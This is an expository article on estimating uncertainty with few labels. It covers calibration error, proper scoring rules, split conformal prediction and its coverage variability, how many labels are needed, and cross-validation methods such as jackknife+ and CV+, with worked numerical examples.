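# Data-centric uncertainty estimation: getting reliable confidence from few labels by reusing labelled data and adding unlabelled data

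## What uncertainty estimates are and where labels and unlabelled data enter

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means indicating, for each prediction a model makes, how far a user can trust it. A model that reads chest X-rays may output the word "pneumonia". An uncertainty estimate might give pneumonia a 70% chance, or flag the scan as unlike anything in the training data and in need of a radiologist's review. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* that neural networks sometimes make mistakes with high confidence. A clinic can pass a doubtful case to a specialist only if something marks it as doubtful.

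Uncertainty estimates take several forms. A probability suits a yes-or-no question or a choice among classes. An interval suits a numerical prediction, such as a house price of between £310,000 and £390,000. A prediction set lists every answer that remains plausible, so the list is longer for harder cases and has only one answer for an easy one. A warning score is a number that rises as the prediction becomes less reliable or the input less familiar. It has no unit, and someone has to choose the level that triggers a warning.

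Any of these can be wrong, and checking them requires labels. A label is the true answer for an input, such as the diagnosis that a biopsy confirmed or the price that the buyer paid. Labels are usually harder to get than inputs. A hospital may hold a million scans but have confirmed diagnoses for only two thousand of them. Data-centric uncertainty estimation aims to produce trustworthy estimates when labels are scarce, by using the labelled data more than once or by adding unlabelled data.

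### Noise and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty would remain however many labels the hospital collected, because two patients with the same scan can have different illnesses. He et al. call this data uncertainty (the older word is aleatoric) and distinguish it from model uncertainty (epistemic), which comes from too little training data, a badly chosen model or an input unlike the training examples. More data can reduce model uncertainty, so this is the kind that scarce labels increase. Simeone and Romano (2025) start their review, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, from this point.

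The boundary between noise and ignorance depends on what is measured. Adding a blood test to the scan makes part of the noise predictable. For a fixed set of measurements, the best possible model would still output 70% for some patients, and that would be correct. The checks that follow measure the combined uncertainty, because they compare predictions with outcomes, and a wrong prediction looks the same whether noise or ignorance caused it.

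### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 20% turn out positive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where f is the model, X is the input and Y is the outcome, which is 0 or 1.

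Suppose a model forecasts which machines in a factory will break down within a month. It gives 100 machines a probability of 0.9, and 80 of them break down. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.2, and 20 break down. The first forecast is too high by 0.1 and the second is exact. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the cases, so here it is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. In symbols, ECE(f) = E|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|, where f(X) is the forecast for a machine with features X, and Y is 1 if the machine breaks down and 0 otherwise.

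Changing the 0.9 to 0.8 brings the error to zero. Forecasting 0.5 for all 200 machines also brings it to zero, because 100 of them break down. A model can therefore be calibrated and still not help anyone decide which machines to service.

Proper scoring rules close this gap. They assign each forecast a penalty based on its outcome, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome; the logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is lowest at q = 0.8. The figures for the factory are as follows.

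| Forecasts for the two groups | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, but it barely registers the miscalibration, which is a reason to report both numbers.

Real models rarely output the same probability twice, so practitioners group the outputs into bins and compare the average forecast with the average outcome in each bin. This can greatly understate the error. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is 1 exactly when X falls in the middle half. The constant forecast ½ has an ECE of zero. Changing it very slightly, to (1 − ε)/2 + εx, raises the ECE to ½, because each output now belongs to a single input whose outcome is certain. With two bins, the measured error of the changed forecast is only ε/4.

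They also prove that no finite sample can certify a low ECE for a model with continuous outputs without assumptions about the data. The binned version, which is nearly always the one people report, can be certified. Adding √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the value measured on n labels gives an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. At 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the addition is about 0.08, which is large compared with a calibration error of a few hundredths.

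Repairing calibration also requires labels. Binning replaces every output in a bin with the outcome frequency among that bin's held-out labels. Isotonic regression fits a nondecreasing curve from old probabilities to new ones. Both minimise squared error (the Brier score) on the held-out labels. Their flexibility requires more labels, because each additional bin needs labels to fill it.

### Split conformal prediction

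For intervals and sets the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true answer. The user picks a miscoverage level α; α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. Conformal prediction is a family of methods, dating from work by Gammerman, Vovk and others in the late 1990s, that reaches the target with any model at all. The split version is the simplest and the most common:

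1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data.
2. For each of the n labelled examples left over, compute a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the true answer fits the prediction badly. For a numerical answer the absolute error will do. For a classifier one can take 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
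4. For a new input, put into the set every candidate answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the scores are errors in predicted house prices and the 90th smallest is £40,000, the set for every new house is the model's prediction plus or minus £40,000. With only eight examples, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every possible answer. A 90% set needs at least nine labelled calibration examples to exclude any answers.

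The coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, counting its own. The set contains the true answer exactly when that score is among the lowest 90, which happens with probability 90/100. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

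The coverage guarantee holds even when the model is bad. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the extreme example of scores that are random noise. The prediction sets are then random selections of answers, large enough to include the correct one 90% of the time but useless. Worse models generally produce larger sets, so comparing conformal methods on coverage alone reveals little about which is better.

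The argument depends on the model not having seen the calibration examples. A model usually fits its training examples too closely, so its errors on them are too small and would make the threshold too low. The labelled data is therefore split, and labels used for calibration are not used for training. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model once for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for most large models.

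The 90% is also an average over both calibration sets and inputs. With few labels, coverage from a particular calibration set can be noticeably above or below 90%. An overall 90% can also combine 99% coverage on easy inputs with 81% on hard ones, if the two kinds are equally common. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple classifier score in step 2, which gives the smallest sets on average, tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

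If the groups are known in advance, setting a separate threshold for each one restores the guarantee within each group, but each group then needs its own calibration labels. This approach does not extend to individual inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must output infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time.

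The proof takes any input x and any answer y, and changes the source of the data so that it produces the pair (x, y) with some tiny probability ε. Under the changed source, y is the correct answer at x, so the method's set at x must contain y with probability at least 0.9. But the chance that n labelled examples include the added pair is at most nε, so the method almost always produces the same set as it would under the original source. The set at x must therefore contain y about as often under the original source. Since y was arbitrary, every possible answer must be in the set at least 90% of the time.

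### Data-centric and model-centric methods

Most attempts to improve uncertainty estimates are model-centric, meaning that they work on the model and leave the labelled data as they are. An ensemble trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Dropout, when used to estimate uncertainty, switches off random parts of one network at prediction time and measures how much the output varies over repeated runs. The Laplace approximation puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wide in the directions where the training loss hardly changes. Temperature scaling rescales all the model's probabilities with one or two numbers fitted to held-out labels. It needs fewer labels than binning but can correct less.

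A data-centric method improves uncertainty estimates by getting more information from data. It can reuse the training labels, measuring errors on examples with models that were not trained on them, so that no separate calibration set is needed. It can also add unlabelled inputs. The boundary with methods that change the model is not sharp, since training on unlabelled inputs changes the network's weights and cross-validation fits several models instead of one. It is therefore more useful to classify a method by where its new information comes from.

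"Data-centric" has another meaning in this field, and a literature search will turn up both. *Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the term for uncertainty about the data themselves rather than about a model's predictions. Its method builds an interval for each entry in a table, such as a table of patient records. It draws extra rows from a statistical model of the table, compresses each row to a few numbers, predicts each feature from the compressed row, and puts a conformal interval around that prediction. The method treats an entry outside its interval as inconsistent with the training data and an entry with a wide interval as uncertain. It uses neither labels nor a diagnostic model.

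*Data-IQ*, by Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues, sorts training examples into Easy, Ambiguous and Hard. The method saves the model at many points during training and records P, the probability each saved model gives to the correct label. The variance of P across the saved models measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of P(1 − P) measures aleatoric uncertainty. An example with P = 0.5 at every point has an epistemic uncertainty of zero and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.25, the maximum, so it counts as Ambiguous. Easy and Hard examples both have low aleatoric uncertainty, but the model confidently predicts the correct label for Easy examples and a wrong label for Hard ones.

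All this is useful for auditing a dataset or deciding which measurement to collect next. It does not provide a way to get a valid 90% interval from fifty labels, even though *Data-SUITE* uses conformal prediction as a component.

### Why inputs alone do not determine labels

Unlabelled scans on their own contain no information about labels, no matter how many there are. Two worlds could have exactly the same scans but opposite labels, so that everyone who is ill in one is healthy in the other. A model that is right 95% of the time in one world would be right 5% of the time in the other. A procedure that uses only the scans must output the same uncertainty estimate in both worlds, so the estimate is badly wrong in at least one of them.

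Labels from one setting help, but they are not enough on their own to determine a classifier's accuracy in another. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with complete knowledge of the labelled data in the first setting and the inputs in the second, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the second can be worked out only if further assumptions fix how labels depend on inputs there.

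A small case shows the difficulty. A model diagnoses an illness from one symptom, which 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people have. At the first hospital half the patients are ill, so 60% have the symptom and the model is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital 78% of patients have the symptom. If this is because more patients are ill, and the symptom is as common as before among both ill and healthy people, then 80% are ill and the model's accuracy is 86%. If the symptom is more common for some other reason, and patients with and without it are as likely to be ill as at the first hospital, the accuracy is about 78%.

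The observations are the same under both readings. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from overlapping bell curves and conclude that a method that estimates the error correctly under one of these assumptions, called label shift and covariate shift, must get it wrong under the other.

Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled data that come from the same source. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) collects the theory, much of which is discouraging. If the process that generates inputs is unrelated to the rule that assigns labels, a Bayesian who has seen the labelled examples learns nothing more about the rule from the unlabelled ones. One theorem covers a finite set of inputs on which every labelling is possible. It shows that a supervised method that fits its training labels perfectly needs no more labels than the best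 semi-supervised method, if it is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. This is because labels elsewhere carry no information about a region that has none.

There is an exception that matters particularly for uncertainty estimates. Error rates and coverage are averages over inputs, and unlabelled data show how common each kind of input is. Mey and Loog describe a method that reweights the labelled examples to match the true frequencies of the inputs. When the chosen model cannot represent the true relation exactly, the method gives a modest improvement over ordinary training in the long run, with no assumption that ties labels to inputs.

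### Assumptions that make unlabelled data useful

Unlabelled inputs show only how often different inputs occur, unless we assume that their distribution carries information about their labels. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Schölkopf and colleagues, describes the standard assumptions of semi-supervised learning as links between the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X).

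Smoothness means that inputs close together tend to share a label. In the cluster assumption, "close" means "in the same cluster", and unlabelled data are good for finding clusters. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes runs through regions where inputs are sparse. The manifold assumption is that inputs with thousands of coordinates, such as images, lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that labels vary smoothly along it. Some authors use the term only for the first part, that inputs lie near such a surface. According to a regression result that Mey and Loog report, this weaker assumption helps little, because a method that uses only labelled data can already adapt to the surface.

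When a strong assumption holds, unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The gap between a model's error and the lowest achievable error normally shrinks like 1/√n in the number of labels n, but under a strong cluster assumption it can shrink exponentially. Mey and Loog also describe a case in which the inputs lie on a closed loop of unknown shape in the plane, with one stretch of the loop positive and the rest negative. If unlabelled points reveal the loop's shape, a learner only has to find the two points where the label changes. If the shape remains unknown, no method can guarantee to learn the labels from any fixed number of examples.

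When the assumption fails, adding unlabelled data can make the model worse than using labelled data alone. Earlier proofs cited in *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) show that how much unlabelled data help is very sensitive to the assumption, so the method in that paper estimates from the data how strong a link to assume.

Causal direction is a rough guide to when the distribution of the inputs is likely to carry information about the rule. If the inputs cause the label, the theory gives no reason to expect this. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms, the clusters among patients may well correspond to diseases. The causal direction is often known in medicine, but not in many other fields.

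The alternative is to add a second source of labels, because the inputs alone may not contain the necessary information. A model, often one that someone else trained on other data, labels the whole unlabelled pool, and the few true labels are used to measure its error. Simeone and Romano list this combination of limited labels and abundant model predictions among recent advances in data efficiency. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 scans as positive, and on 200 scans with confirmed diagnoses its positive rate is 5 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 25%. The 200 labels are needed only to estimate the model's average error, and if the model is reasonably accurate, its error varies much less from scan to scan than the diagnosis does.

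## Working out how many labels an estimate needs

A hospital that aims for 90% coverage and sets its conformal threshold from 100 labelled scans may get 93% or 86%, because the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Seeing more patients with the same threshold won't bring the coverage closer to 90%. If the scores are continuous and the examples independent, the spread of this coverage across calibration sets depends only on the number of calibration labels and the allowed error rate α, here 10%. The hospital can therefore work out how many labels it needs before choosing a model.

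### How much coverage varies

With n calibration labels, the threshold is the l-th smallest calibration score, where l = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. For each calibration score, the share of all possible cases with a lower score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The threshold's coverage is this share for the l-th smallest score, so it behaves like the l-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

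That number is below a level t exactly when at least l of the n numbers are below t. The chance of this is the same as the chance of getting at least l heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. The number therefore has a Beta(l, n+1−l) distribution, with mean l/(n+1) and variance l(n+1−l)/((n+1)²(n+2)), which is roughly α(1−α)/(n+2). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the coin-tossing version and showed that tied scores cannot make low coverage more likely.

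The result doesn't require independence. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the same distribution from exchangeability, a weaker assumption, by counting ranks. If the sets contained the true answer in k of the first m new cases, they contain it in the next one with probability (l+k)/(n+m+1). This probability rises with k because each success is slight evidence that this particular threshold is high.

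With ten labels and α = 0.1, l is 10. Coverage is then below 80% only if all ten random numbers are below 0.8, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The same calculation for larger calibration sets gives these figures.

| Calibration labels | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% | 10.7% |
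| 30 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.95 points | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Average coverage barely changes with the size of the calibration set, so the usual guarantee reveals little about small sets. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which adds unlabelled inputs to small calibration sets, states that coverage at n = 10 overshoots 90% by about 0.066. That figure is actually the average distance from 90% in either direction, which measures spread. The average overshoot is 10/11 − 0.9, or about 0.009.

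Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration labels for most purposes. With that many labels, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

When there are few labels, rounding can make low coverage more likely after a label is added. With 18 labels, the threshold is the largest score and average coverage is 94.7%. With 19, the threshold is the second largest score and average coverage drops to 90%, so the chance of coverage below 80% rises from 1.8% to 8.3%. Marques F. gives 14 labels as the minimum for staying within 10 points of the target with 95% probability, but 19 labels do not meet that criterion. Published minimums tend to fall where the rounding is favourable, so it is wise to add a few labels to them.

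All of this assumes that the calibration examples resemble the new cases and do not depend on one another. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, treat violations of these two assumptions separately. A change in the new cases shifts the coverage that a given threshold achieves, while dependence among the calibration examples changes the distribution of the threshold itself. For example, five scans from each of twenty patients will usually estimate the threshold less precisely than one scan from each of a hundred patients.

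### Guaranteeing a minimum for one predictor

With 100 labels, slightly under half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about a tenth give coverage below 86%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, regard this as unacceptable for safety-critical engineering, where only one predictor goes into service. They propose choosing a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then raising the threshold until the probability of coverage above the minimum, calculated from the Beta distribution, reaches that confidence level.

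For 100 labels, a minimum coverage of 90% and a confidence of 95%, the threshold moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the intervals become about 19% wider if the errors follow a bell curve. A finite interval now requires at least 29 calibration labels, up from nine under the ordinary guarantee, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05.

Vovk also gives a cruder recipe that avoids the Beta distribution by calibrating at α − √(−ln δ/(2n)) instead of α, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the same demand, this recipe needs more than (−ln 0.05)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 150 labels, to produce a finite interval. The exact calculation takes one line in most statistical software, so there is little reason to collect the extra labels the cruder recipe needs.

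Checking the coverage afterwards also takes labels, because a finite test set adds noise. With 1,000 calibration labels and 100 test labels, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, nearly all of it from the test set, so a measured coverage of 87% would not indicate a fault.

### Classes and groups

When each class or group has its own threshold, n in the Beta distribution is the number of calibration labels in that class or group alone. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, where calibration with 100 labels per class takes 100,000 labels.

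Even then, around 90 of the 1,000 classes would end up with coverage below 86%, because each class's coverage is drawn separately from the distribution. Rare classes require more labelling, because few of the randomly sampled examples belong to them. If one scan in a hundred shows a certain disease, the hospital must label about 10,000 scans to get 100 examples of it.

### Measuring calibration error

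A measured calibration error is also an estimate from limited labels, and in small samples it is usually too high. Suppose the factory forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 are exactly right. Among 100 new machines in each group, the breakdowns will rarely number exactly 80 and 20, and the gap between forecast and frequency will average about 0.032. The expected calibration error adds up absolute gaps, so a gap in one group cannot cancel a gap in the other. The measured error therefore averages about 0.032 even though the true error is zero. Dividing each group into ten bins of ten machines raises that average to about 0.10.

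Wide bins can hide real miscalibration, but narrow bins with few labels add spurious miscalibration to the estimate. In a bin with n_b labels and outcome frequency p, chance alone adds p(1−p)/n_b to the expected squared gap. The bin's weight is n_b/n, so it adds p(1−p)/n to the total, and B bins add roughly B times as much. This error can be corrected by estimating each bin's contribution and subtracting it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to √B with this correction and in proportion to B without it. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by 10 with the correction and by 100 without it.

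They also worked out how many labels it takes to repair calibration. Repair by binning, with B bins, takes on the order of B/ε² labels to reach a calibration error of ε. Their alternative first fits a smooth curve with a few parameters to the labels, then bins the curve's values and outputs the average value in each bin. This takes on the order of 1/ε² + B labels. For ten bins and a target error of 0.05, ignoring constants, binning alone takes 4,000 labels and their method takes 410. Their method needs fewer because all the labels help to fit the same curve.

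Someone who only needs an upper limit on the binned error can ignore the bias, because it tends to make the estimate too high. This is why the margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) from the previous section works for any number of bins. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,400 labels, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 15,000.

### What splitting costs the model

Setting aside labels for calibration can make a model less accurate, and for linear regression the loss can be calculated. With d predictors drawn from independent normal distributions, noise of variance 1 and n₁ training labels, the fitted model's expected squared error is 1 + d/(n₁−d−1). With 20 predictors and 100 labels, this error is 1.25 if all the labels are used for training and 1.69 if only half are, so the typical error and the interval width grow by about 16%. With 1,000 labels, training on half increases them by about 1%.

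Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, look for the split between training and calibration labels that gives the shortest intervals. They show that one part of the excess length shrinks as the model improves and the other shrinks like 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of calibration labels. They choose the split that balances the two. For linear regression, the training and calibration sets should be similar in size. Flexible models learn more slowly, so they need a larger share of the labels for training. For a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby examples, the number of training labels should grow like n₂ to the power 1 + d/4, where d is the number of input features.

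Their practical recipe avoids training on the full data again and again:

1. Cut the labelled data into several small subsets.
2. In each subset, try training shares from 40% to 90% and note which gives the shortest intervals.
3. Average these shares, and use the growth rule to extrapolate to the full dataset.

In simulations with five predictors and 2,000 labels, the best share of labels to use for training was about half for linear regression and over 90% for the kernel method and neural networks. On a dataset of 824 concrete strength measurements, the best training share was 66% for subsets of 206. From this, the recipe extrapolated a best share of 88% for the full dataset, which agreed with direct trials.

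The exponents are less reliable than the trials because they come from balancing two terms, which differs from minimising their sum. When Das and colleagues balance the squared deviations in length instead, their rule for linear regression changes so that n₁ grows like √n₂. If we ignore constants, that would leave only about 44 of 2,000 labels for training.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, reach a compatible answer for linear models that predict quantiles or medians. They bound the gap between the interval's length and the ideal length by a constant times 1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m), with n training and m calibration labels. When α is not too small, the square-root terms dominate, and the training and calibration sets should be of the same order of size. When α is small, the term 1/(α²n) dominates, and more training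 data is needed. Balancing this term against 1/√m gives m proportional to α⁴n². (The paper has n⁴ instead of n², which does not follow from its bound.) In their simulations with 5,000 calibration labels, the gap shrank roughly like 1/n at the smallest α and like 1/√n at the largest, as the bound predicts.

Neither analysis accounts for the spread of coverage. An 88% training share on the concrete data leaves 99 labels for calibration, which gives coverage a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A sensible approach is to make the calibration set large enough for the precision the application requires and use the remaining labels for training, if enough remain. With 200 labels, there may well be too few left, since keeping coverage within 5 points of 90% takes at least 128 for calibration and leaves at most 72 for training. Cross-validation is one way to avoid this trade-off, because it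 uses every label for both training and calibration. *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) adapted it to conformal prediction.

The table collects the requirements for α = 0.1. The three coverage targets at 95% probability are Marques F.'s minimums.

| Target | Labels needed, besides those for training |
|---|---|
| A finite prediction interval with 90% average coverage | 9 |
| At least 90% coverage from one predictor, with 95% confidence | 29 |
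| Coverage within 5 points of 90%, with 95% probability | 128 |
| Coverage within 2 points of 90%, with about 96% probability | 1,000 |
| Coverage within 1 point of 90%, with 95% probability | 3,448 |
| Coverage within half a point of 90%, with 95% probability | 13,821 |
| Separate thresholds for 1,000 classes, each with a standard deviation of 3 points | 100,000 |
| Upper limit on binned calibration error, 0.05 above the measured value, with 95% confidence | about 2,400 |

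## Calibrating on the training labels by cross-validation

Cross-validation fits several models, each with a different part of the data left out, and measures each model's errors on its left-out part. With 200 labels and ten parts, each model trains on 180 labels, and each of the 200 labels gives one error. A linear regression with 20 predictors has a typical error about 11% larger when trained on 72 labels, as in the single split above, than when trained on 180. But cross-validation takes more computation and usually has a weaker worst-case guarantee.

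### Why training errors are too small

A model's errors on its training examples are too small to calibrate with, because the model was fitted to those examples. In the earlier example of linear regression with 20 predictors and 100 labels, the average squared error is 0.80 on the training examples and 1.25 on new ones. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval based on the training errors covers only about 81% of new cases.

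One-nearest-neighbour prediction is an extreme case. For a new house, it outputs the price of the training house closest in floor area. Suppose there are nine training houses.

| Floor area (m²) | Price | Nearest other house (m²) | Price of that house | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £210,000 | 58 | £240,000 | £30,000 |
| 58 | £240,000 | 50 | £210,000 | £30,000 |
| 70 | £250,000 | 79 | £290,000 | £40,000 |
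| 79 | £290,000 | 70 | £250,000 | £40,000 |
| 90 | £310,000 | 79 | £290,000 | £20,000 |
| 102 | £330,000 | 110 | £380,000 | £50,000 |
| 110 | £380,000 | 102 | £330,000 | £50,000 |
| 121 | £390,000 | 110 | £380,000 | £10,000 |
| 135 | £450,000 | 121 | £390,000 | £60,000 |

Each training house is its own nearest neighbour, so every training error is zero. The naive interval for a new house of 130 m² is therefore £450,000 ± £0. If we instead remove each house in turn and predict its price from the other eight, the errors range from £10,000 to £60,000, which is realistic for this predictor.

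### The jackknife and jackknife+

The jackknife is an old statistical method that turns leave-one-out errors into an interval:

1. For each labelled example i, fit a model μ₋ᵢ on all the others and record the error Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.
2. Fit one more model μ on all n examples.
3. For a new input x, output μ(x) plus or minus the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest error.

With nine houses and α = 0.1, the third step gives the largest error, £60,000, so the interval for the 130 m² house is £390,000 to £510,000.

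The errors in this procedure come from models trained on eight houses, but the centre of the interval comes from a model trained on nine. The difference matters here because the prediction of £450,000 depends entirely on the 135 m² house. Without that house, the prediction would be £390,000.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, correct this by using the leave-one-out models for the new prediction too. The jackknife+ interval runs

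- from the ⌊α(n+1)⌋-th smallest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ
- to the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

For the nine houses, these are the lowest and highest of all the values. Eight of the models predict £450,000, with errors of up to £50,000, so their values lie between £400,000 and £500,000. The model without the 135 m² house predicts £390,000 with an error of £60,000, which gives £330,000 and £450,000. The jackknife+ interval is therefore £330,000 to £500,000. It is wider than the jackknife interval and extends lower, because removing the 135 m² house lowers the prediction by £60,000.

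A more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax, subtracts the jackknife's error threshold from the lowest leave-one-out prediction and adds it to the highest. This gives an interval of £330,000 to £510,000. The jackknife requires fitting the model n + 1 times, and the other two methods require n.

### Methods with fewer fits

Fitting a model n times often takes too much computation. CV+, also from Barber and colleagues, divides the data into K equal parts, called folds, and fits K models, each without one fold. It then applies the jackknife+ formula, using for each example the model fitted without its fold. Five or ten folds are common. If we put houses 1, 4 and 7 of the table in one fold, 2, 5 and 8 in the second and the rest in the third, CV+ again gives £330,000 to £500,000, with three fits instead of nine. In general, its intervals are slightly wider than those of jackknife+ because each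 model trains on fewer examples.

Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk first supported with experiments on spam detection and no theory, also takes K fits. It tests every candidate answer y separately. For each labelled example, it uses the model that did not see that example and compares the nonconformity score of y with the example's own score. Candidate y stays in the set if

(1 + number of examples whose score is at least that of y) / (n + 1) > α.

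This works for classes as well as numbers because it can use any score. For numerical answers and absolute errors, the resulting set always lies inside the CV+ interval, but it may consist of several separate intervals.

Many practitioners already average an ensemble of models, each trained on a bootstrap sample, which is a random draw of examples with replacement. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, obtain the leave-one-out predictions from the same ensemble:

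1. Draw B bootstrap samples and fit a model on each.
2. For each example i, average only the models whose samples happen to omit i. With samples of size n, about 37% of them do.
3. Treat this average as μ₋ᵢ and apply the jackknife+ formula.

The method requires B model fits, the same number as the ensemble itself, whereas wrapping jackknife+ around a separate ensemble for each of the n omitted examples requires B × n. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, with 40 training examples, about 20 models in each average and 40 draws per sample, the method required roughly 55 fits instead of 800. Coverage was near the 90% target on three real datasets, and neither approach gave consistently narrower intervals.

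The guarantee for this method requires B to be random. Every bootstrap sample omits the new case, but only some omit a given training example, so fixing B makes the method treat the two differently. Drawing B from a suitable binomial distribution removes the asymmetry. Kim and colleagues expect the choice between a random and a fixed B to make little practical difference when the ensemble is large.

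### Where the 1 − 2α guarantee comes from

Jackknife+ and its bootstrap version guarantee average coverage of only 1 − 2α, so a user who asks for 90% is guaranteed 80% on average. The guarantee for CV+ and cross-conformal prediction is lower still, by the smaller of 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1) and (1 − K/n)/(K + 1). With ten folds and the same 90% target, it is about 71% for 200 labels and 78% for 1,000.

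The reason is easiest to see in cross-conformal prediction. Each fold of m examples gives the candidate y a p-value of (r + 1)/(m + 1), where r is the number of examples in the fold that score at least as high as y. The true answer's p-value is at most α with probability at most α, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. When folds are large, cross-conformal prediction keeps y if the average of the K p-values is above approximately α.

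Averaging p-values that depend on one another can double the error rate. Suppose a p-value P₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. Let P₂ equal 0.2 − P₁ when P₁ is below 0.2, and equal P₁ otherwise. Then P₂ is also uniform, so both are valid. But their average is 0.1 whenever P₁ is below 0.2, so rejecting when the average is at most 0.1 gives an error rate of 20% instead of 10%.

However the p-values depend on each other, the probability that their average is at most α cannot exceed 2α. Let g(p) = 2 − p/α for p below 2α, and 0 above it. Each p-value is uniform, so g has mean 2α, and so does the average of the g values. If the average p-value is at most α, the average of the g values is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 2α, because g is never negative.

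The bad example is rare in practice. If all folds gave the same p-value, the error rate would be α. If two folds gave independent p-values, their average would fall below 0.1 only 2% of the time, so coverage would be 98%. *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which the averages fell between these two cases, depending on how stable the learning algorithm was. Coverage is therefore usually between 1 − α and 1, although it can fall below 1 − α if the algorithm is unstable.

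With one example per fold, each p-value can only be ½ or 1, so jackknife+ needs a different proof. Barber and colleagues treat it as a tournament between cases, for example 99 labelled examples and one new case. For every pair, they fit a model without either case, and the case with the larger error wins the match. If the jackknife+ interval misses the new case, the new case must have won at least 90 of its 99 matches.

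If the cases had a consistent order of difficulty, only ten of them could win that often. But every pair has its own model, so the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In a group of 19 cases, each could beat all 81 cases outside the group and nine of the other 18 inside it, for a total of 90 wins. Counting the matches shows that 19 is the maximum. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance of a miss is at most 19%.

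### Pathological and stable algorithms

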